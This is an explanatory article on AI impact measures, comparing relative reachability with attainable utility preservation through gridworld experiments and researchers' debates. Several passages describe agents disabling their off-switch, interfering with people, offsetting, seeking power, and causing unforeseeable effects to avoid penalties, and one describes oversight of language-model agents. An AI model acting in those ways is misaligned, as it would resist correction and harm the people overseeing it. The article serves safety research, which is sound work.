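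Krakovna objected to Turner's choice in a 2018 comment. She wrote that penalizing gains does counteract the incentive to gain power, but could also "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She pointed out that nothing in the gridworld marks the switch as a supervisor's instruction. It could equally be an obstacle, like a faulty timer that stops the machine. The agent ought to disable such a timer, but a penalty on all changes would discourage it from doing so. To behave well in both cases, the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from, information the gridworld doesn't provide.

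This is the conflict that Krakovna noted in her breakdown of design choices. Counting only losses gives the asymmetry she wanted, in which an agent is penalized less for catching a falling vase than for pushing it off the table. Turner wanted corrigibility, or openness to correction, which comes from counting all changes. Krakovna's obstacle shows that neither rule is right in general. If a designer must choose without further information, the error in Turner's rule seems safer, since a machine that stays off because of a faulty timer can be switched on again. But an agent following his rule also routinely avoids many harmless improvements.

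### How different are the two methods?

In the same comment, Krakovna wrote that the biggest difference between AUP and RR was the penalty on gains. Turner strongly disagreed, and suspected that she was picturing AUP as a variant of RR. He argued that to use RR in the real world, an agent must turn its observations into beliefs about the world's physical state, decide how much each difference between states matters, and cope when its way of describing the world changes. The 2018 version of AUP used goals defined over sequences of actions and observations, so the agent needed only a model that predicts what it will observe. Turner later added a note to his reply, saying he now understood that she had meant the biggest difference in which desiderata the methods satisfy, and that he didn't object to that view.

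The argument resumed in April 2019, when Turner asked on the forum for the best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. Krakovna's reply treated AUP as a measure of changes to the world, and Turner responded that people kept thinking AUP was about the state of the world, however often he told them otherwise. Krakovna asked what he meant, since in a Markov decision process the AUP penalty is clearly a function of the state. She asked whether an agent in the real world would receive the same penalty whatever state it was in, and requested a definition covering the intermediate case, where the agent sees only part of the state. She also agreed with another commenter that if AUP did not penalize effects on the world, "impact measure" was a confusing name and "optimization regularization" would be better. Turner thought the word "impact" still fitted, because he used it to mean how much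 a change matters to someone, not how different the world looks afterwards.

In answer to her question, Shah wrote that the penalty certainly depends on the state, since an agent that moved to a state where it had taken over the world would receive a large penalty. Turner's point was about how to explain what AUP does. Whether a man is wearing shoes helps to predict if he is about to leave the house, but he leaves because of his plan for the day. Similarly, one can explain AUP without listing states, by saying that it discourages an agent from gaining the kind of power that helps with almost any goal and from making changes that would block many goals.

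### Blue vases and green vases

Krakovna then tried to make Turner's claim precise. An agent might describe the same room in more or less detail. She called a measure representation-invariant if its values stay the same under every description detailed enough to express the true reward.

RR as first defined fails this test. Suppose an agent's description has two states, "vase" and "no vase". Breaking the vase makes one of the two unreachable, so RR is 0.5. Now suppose the description distinguishes a blue vase from a green one, and the agent can repaint the vase. Breaking it makes two of the three states unreachable, so RR rises to 0.67, although nothing about the vase has changed. Measuring the reachability of sets of states fixes this, because "a vase of either color" then counts as one option, as before.

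Attainable utility has the same weakness if the designer picks the rewards carelessly. The extra detail doesn't affect a reward for having a vase in the room, but a random reward over the finer description may assign different values to blue and green vases, which changes the penalty. Krakovna concluded that AUP and the version of RR that uses sets are invariant under the same condition, which is that the designer must define them over the coarsest description that still captures the true reward. This is a strong argument against treating invariance as an advantage unique to AUP. The condition is also hard to meet, because a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which details are safe to ignore.

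### The painted wall

Shah had reached a similar view about the methods as a whole. He accepted that Turner's explanations were very different from Krakovna's, but did not think moving from states to goals was as fundamental as Turner believed. If RR penalized gains as well as losses, one could defend it with the same arguments about power.

Turner answered with an example in which you are in a room and have two choices. You can paint part of a wall yellow, which you can do only now and can't undo within any period you care about, or you can ravage the environment around you, which you could do at any time. Relative reachability counts the painting as the larger impact, while attainable utility counts the ravaging as larger, which matches common sense.

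A small model with 1,024 states shows why. Nine features of the surroundings are each intact or ruined, ruin is permanent, and the wall is either painted or bare. If you do nothing now, you can still reach all 512 states with a bare wall, because you could ruin any combination of features later. Painting the wall closes off all 512. Ruining all nine features and leaving the wall bare closes off only 511, because the fully ruined state with a bare wall is still reachable. For attainable utility, each state gets a random value between 0 and 1, and the attainable value is the highest value among the states still reachable.

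| Deviation measure | Paint the wall | Ravage the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| RR over whole states | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Attainable utility, random values (average) | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| RR over separate features | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The second row supports Turner. After painting the wall, you still have 512 states to choose from, and one of them is almost certainly about as good as the best you had before, whereas the ravaging leaves you with a single state. RR can't capture this difference because it counts each lost state as a separate loss, even when a near-equivalent has replaced it.

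The third row is Shah's reply. After talking with Turner, he agreed that AUP would penalize an ordinary irreversible act such as painting a wall much less than RR does, so a larger share of AUP's penalty falls on gaining power. He said this was because goals usually concern only some aspects of the world, and that RR could gain the same benefit if the designer described the state by its features. The model has ten features with two values each, so an agent might want to reach any of twenty feature values. Painting the wall closes off one of them, and ravaging the surroundings closes off nine.

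Shah also distinguished two things that the discussion had conflated. The first is a theory of why things matter to people, under which an event has a large impact on you if it changes your ability to get what you want. The second is a method for training an agent, which has to approximate that theory with stand-in goals because nobody can write down what people really want. Much of Turner's case for AUP concerned the theory, and RR had no comparable theory behind it. On the method, the formulas support Shah and Krakovna, since changing the list of things whose attainability either measure tracks can turn it into something close to the other, though Turner's wall shows that the choice of list still matters a great deal.

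Turner continued to defend the theory. His posts on impact regularization include *World State Is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, from October 2019. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that comparing how well an agent can satisfy different reward functions was the more general approach, and that reaching a particular state was a special case of it.

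## Testing the choices: gridworld results and doubts about larger settings

Krakovna's 2019 post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reported her group's experiment on the separate design choices, in four gridworlds. The group combined three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) with the different baselines, and these combinations went wrong:

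| Gridworld | Bad behavior | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away from the person | RR or attainable utility with the starting state baseline |
| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Any discounted measure with the initial inaction baseline, and undiscounted RR with that baseline if it counts gains |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Unreachability with any baseline |
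| Survival | Disables the off-switch | RR or attainable utility that counts only losses |

Unreachability with the starting state baseline stays out of the first row by luck. In Sushi, the agent can never restore the exact starting arrangement, so this penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to touch the dish, but according to the post, it arguably succeeds for the wrong reason.

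In Vase, the undiscounted measures do better for a sounder reason, since they ignore the small delay that rescuing the vase causes. If RR also penalizes gains in reachability, the agent starts offsetting again, because saving the vase keeps states reachable that are lost in the baseline, where the vase breaks.

Krakovna concluded that the deviation measure acts as a filter on the baseline. The right measure can hide a flaw in the baseline, but an agent penalized with the unreachability measure put the box in the corner whichever baseline was used. Filtering also has a drawback, because a measure that ignores delay gives no penalty to an agent that breaks a vase and spends a long time mending it.

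### Turner's seven agents

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds in their version of the experiment. Options is the Box world, Correction is Survival, and Offset is the vase on the belt. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should let it pass. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task and lost 2 from a hidden performance score if it caused the side effect. Each trial used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

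| Agent | Design | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise baseline, all changes, rollouts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Standard | No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model-free AUP | AUP without rollouts | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Starting state AUP | AUP with that baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
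| Inaction AUP | AUP with initial inaction | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Decrease AUP | AUP counting losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

AUP passes all five tests and RR passes three. The lower rows show why RR fails the other two. AUP fails only Offset when it uses the initial inaction baseline, and only Correction when it counts just losses. RR had both features, so Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted all changes, though they did not run that version. The difference in scores is evidence about those two choices, but little evidence about whether to measure goals or states.

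Their main argument for goals was that they require less computation. RR needs the reachability of every state from every other state, which is over a million values in a world with 1,024 states. Thirty auxiliary rewards with five actions need about 150,000 values in the same world, and in practice five random rewards were enough.

The score also depends on the choice of tests. The standard agent passes Offset and Interference because it has no penalty to reduce, so these two tests detect only faults that a penalty introduces. In 2021, Krakovna told AXRP that she was less excited about the test with the vase on the belt, because a better task reward would remove the problem. The five tests did not include her door example. If it had replaced Offset, Inaction AUP would probably have come first.

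The two groups' results differed on one combination, the starting state baseline in the off-switch world. Krakovna reported in her post that agents counting all changes left the switch alone, but Turner's starting-state agent, which also counted all changes, disabled it. Turner's result is easier to explain, because an agent that compares everything with a starting state in which it was running will treat its own shutdown as a large change.

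### A gap of 1 instead of 250

Model-free AUP fails the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for each step on which the agent is running, and the discount factor is 0.996. An agent that disables the switch now can run forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, and Turner and colleagues put the value of this at 0.996 × 250 = 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the gap between them, which is only 1. After scaling and weighting, that costs the agent about 0.003, while the goal is worth 1. (The agent is also running during the step it waits, so the gap should strictly be 0, which makes the failure worse.)

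The value of doing nothing is so high because attainable utility is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. A rollout removes this assumption by having the agent do nothing for several steps before the comparison. By then, an agent that disabled the switch can still attain 250, while one that left it alone has been turned off and can attain 0. The gap is now 250, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Without rollouts, it did so only when λ was above 1, where the goal is no longer worth reaching.

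### Deriving a penalty from future tasks

RR and AUP both started as formulas that seemed to capture impact. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues started instead by asking why side effects matter. They answered that people will want other things done in the same place afterward. Breaking a vase matters, for example, because someone may later ask the agent to put flowers in it.

They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to do an unknown next task. Each possible task *i* is to reach one goal state, and all goal states are equally likely. If the agent would need $N_i$ steps to get there, the task is worth $\gamma^{N_i}$.

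By itself, this reward leads to interference. One example has two states, one where the sushi is on the belt and one where a person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, and only the second state remains reachable. With γ at 0.99, the average value of the two tasks is 0.5 once the sushi is gone and 0.995 while it is still there, so the agent stops the person from eating it. This incentive disappears only if the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

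To prevent this, the researchers added an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task and then sets off for the same goal. The real agent collects its reward only when both have arrived:

$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's state and *s′* is the baseline state. The reference agent can't reach sushi that the person has eaten, so saving the sushi earns nothing. If the reference agent is 5 steps from a goal and the real agent is 15 steps away, the value falls from 0.95 to 0.86. If the real agent is 3 steps away, it has to wait, and the value stays at 0.95.

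This construction let Krakovna and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total of future-task reward that a policy π collects from the start when there is no current task, and let π′ be the baseline policy of doing nothing. In symbols, an interference incentive means that some policy has

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In a world without chance events, no policy does. The larger of the two step counts is never less than the reference agent's, so no policy can get more than $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$ for a task at any step, and doing nothing gets exactly that. The proof no longer works with chance events, because they may affect the two agents differently.

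On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised another limitation. The definition doesn't rank policies other than doing nothing, and their ranking matters once a task gives the agent a reason to act. Krakovna agreed and said the definition was the best she had come up with, not the final answer.

### How close the new method is to relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues noted that their reward creates the same incentives as RR when nothing happens by chance. Rohin Shah worked out the relation in detail. Averaged over all goals *g*, the value of future tasks is

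$$V_{\text{future}}(s, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{g} R(s'; g) - d_{RR}(s;\, s')$$

The sum depends only on the baseline state. With the starting state or initial inaction baseline, the agent can't influence the sum, so only the RR penalty affects behavior. With the stepwise baseline, the agent's actions change later baselines, so it can increase the sum by taking the sushi off the belt. The new method therefore needs the initial inaction baseline, which its inventors recommended for other reasons.

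Shah also found that the two methods differ in timing. RR applies its full weight β at every step, so the agent can reduce the total penalty by finishing early. The new method removes this extra reason to hurry by multiplying β by 1 − γ until the task ends. Krakovna told AXRP that she found the similarity between the methods reassuring, because her original formula had been somewhat ad hoc and she had now derived nearly the same one in a principled way.

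The tests used Sushi, Box, two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can save time by getting boxes stuck, and a room with a vase on the shortest path. The table shows the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the other environments.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
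| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The method for setting β had improved since the first paper. The researchers chose the highest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it with the neural network, so they didn't need a score that already included the side effects.

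The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could run on it, but left about a third of the boxes stuck, compared with about a quarter in the puzzle with two. That is much better than using no extra reward, but weak for a method that would have to work in far larger worlds.

In 2020, Turner's group had more success with AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger gridworlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary reward was enough there. The group obtained it by training a small network to compress the agent's observations into one number, without giving it any information about side effects. The agent still completed its tasks and sometimes earned more task reward than an agent with no penalty. Krakovna called the results encouraging. In 2021, she and Turner both wanted to see AUP tested in a simulated three-dimensional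 world.

### Air molecules, butterflies and chaos

When Turner asked in April 2019 for reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures, Krakovna listed three concerns, beginning with the one that worried her most.

Most changes in the real world, such as those in heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules, don't matter to anyone, so random reward functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would ignore them, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. Krakovna wanted designing an impact measure to be easier than learning human values in general. She thought a method by Shah and others might already meet this standard, since it infers what people care about from how they have arranged a room, without further human input.

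On AXRP in 2021, Filan asked Turner about molecules. Turner's practical answer was to give the auxiliary goals the same format as the task reward, which will already refer to objects rather than particles. This deals with the molecules, but it relies on the designer having described the task in terms that also cover everything else people care about.

Any action may have butterfly effects, which are large effects that nobody can foresee. Taking a different route to work, for example, may change which people are born. People hold each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. If a penalty followed the same rule, an agent could avoid the penalty by causing butterfly effects on purpose. Krakovna's only remedy in 2019 was to limit how well the agent could predict the effects of its actions, which would make the agent less useful.

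She also suggested on AXRP rewarding the agent for acting in ways people can understand. In her example, Charlie wants biscuits for breakfast, but the agent serves apricots because this will eventually change how Charlie votes. No one could make sense of that choice, so the agent would have a reason to serve the biscuits. She did not know whether this would work.

In a chaotic world, where small differences keep growing, every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, and different actions lead to entirely different sets of states. Under a measure based on exact states, nearly everything would count as lost whatever the agent did. Krakovna thought a measure based on goals could still work, because breaking a vase makes it harder to satisfy a reward for having vases, even if no molecule is where it would otherwise have been. She expected chaos to cause no trouble given a good set of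 goals, so this concern reduces to the problem of irrelevant factors. It also supports Turner's preference for goals over states.

Krakovna wrote that if any of these problems remained, impact measures would penalize harmless actions along with harmful ones, and making agents safe would make them much less useful. She thought the best way to find out was to test the measures beyond gridworlds, for instance on Atari games.

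Another commenter thought AUP aimed to prevent only catastrophes, not ordinary side effects. A system that was safe only in this sense couldn't be trusted with everyday jobs such as inventing a better widget.

### Pigeons, cats and power

Turner addressed this difference in aims in July 2020, in the comments on Krakovna's post about baselines. Stuart Armstrong had argued that the red-light example showed a need for more "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are and why they matter, such as why a pedestrian dying is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the example concerned only the baseline. She said the deviation measure is what should distinguish the two effects, and that relative reachability and attainable utility can do this because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

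Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, found this hard to believe. He imagined a vehicle that must run over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about such choices, and he doubted that anyone could reproduce them by adjusting constants in a formula for lost options. Krakovna said she had not meant to rule out semantic structure, but wanted to use as little of it as possible. She thought an agent might learn it by observing the world, and the designer could then use it to weight different states or goals. Holtman pointed out that even a simple signal, such as a button the owner presses to show dislike, draws on everything the owner knows about what matters.

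Turner then separated two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop very capable AI systems from seeking power in ways that lead to catastrophe. The other is to prevent unwanted side effects, such as broken vases or ten dead cats instead of two dead pigeons. He cared mostly about the first, because he thought preventing side effects was hopeless without it, at least for a superhuman agent. He expected that a clean solution to power-seeking, if one existed, would need no semantic structure.

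He agreed that fully preventing side effects would need it. Some effects are bad only because of what people value, and others are too far away to reduce the agent's own options. He gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet. At the discount factor from his gridworlds, a reward 5,000 steps away keeps only about two billionths of its value, so breaking that vase would carry almost no penalty.

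Holtman doubted that a designer could address even power-seeking without a richer model. He thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic when parties with different goals compete, so the designer would need to represent at least two of them. Turner thought a minimal design only needed to keep the AI system from gaining much power. Turner's distinction answers Holtman's question about cats and pigeons, but it leaves out much of what Krakovna set out to do, since her work began with the vase example.

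### What they thought later

By September 2021, Turner was less hopeful about using impact measures on very capable AI systems. He told AXRP that even if someone built a reliable way to set how much impact a system could have, competing companies would each have a reason to raise the limit a little. Impact measures also don't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers gave it. He had come to think that maximizing any written objective was the wrong way to get good behavior.

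Turner had also moved on to a question that AUP had left open. In 2019, he could not formally explain why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should prevent side effects that people care about. His attempt to explain this led to his paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which proved that under certain symmetries, most goals favor the choice that keeps more outcomes open.

Krakovna said in May 2021 that the conceptual work excited her most. She thought ideas such as interference would help people understand what they want from AI systems even if nobody ever used an impact measure, and that the test cases could also be used to test learned reward functions. She also warned on AXRP that a measure that seemed to work might lead designers to leave out better safeguards.

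She later told Turner that she had also moved on from impact measures, and agreed that they were not very useful for alignment except for clearing up confusion. She valued his work on power-seeking more than he did. Turner doubted that anyone would ever look back and call it essential to solving alignment. Krakovna thought it was plausible that someone would, and said she often used his paper to explain the problem to machine learning researchers.

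Other researchers have continued to use the design. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents by having weaker models or simple checks score each proposed action against a cautious default. Their method raises the penalty's weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, it kept the rate of harm close to a target set in advance. This rule replaces the trial-and-error search for β, but it raises the weight only after harm has occurred, so it suits mistakes that people can tolerate more than once.
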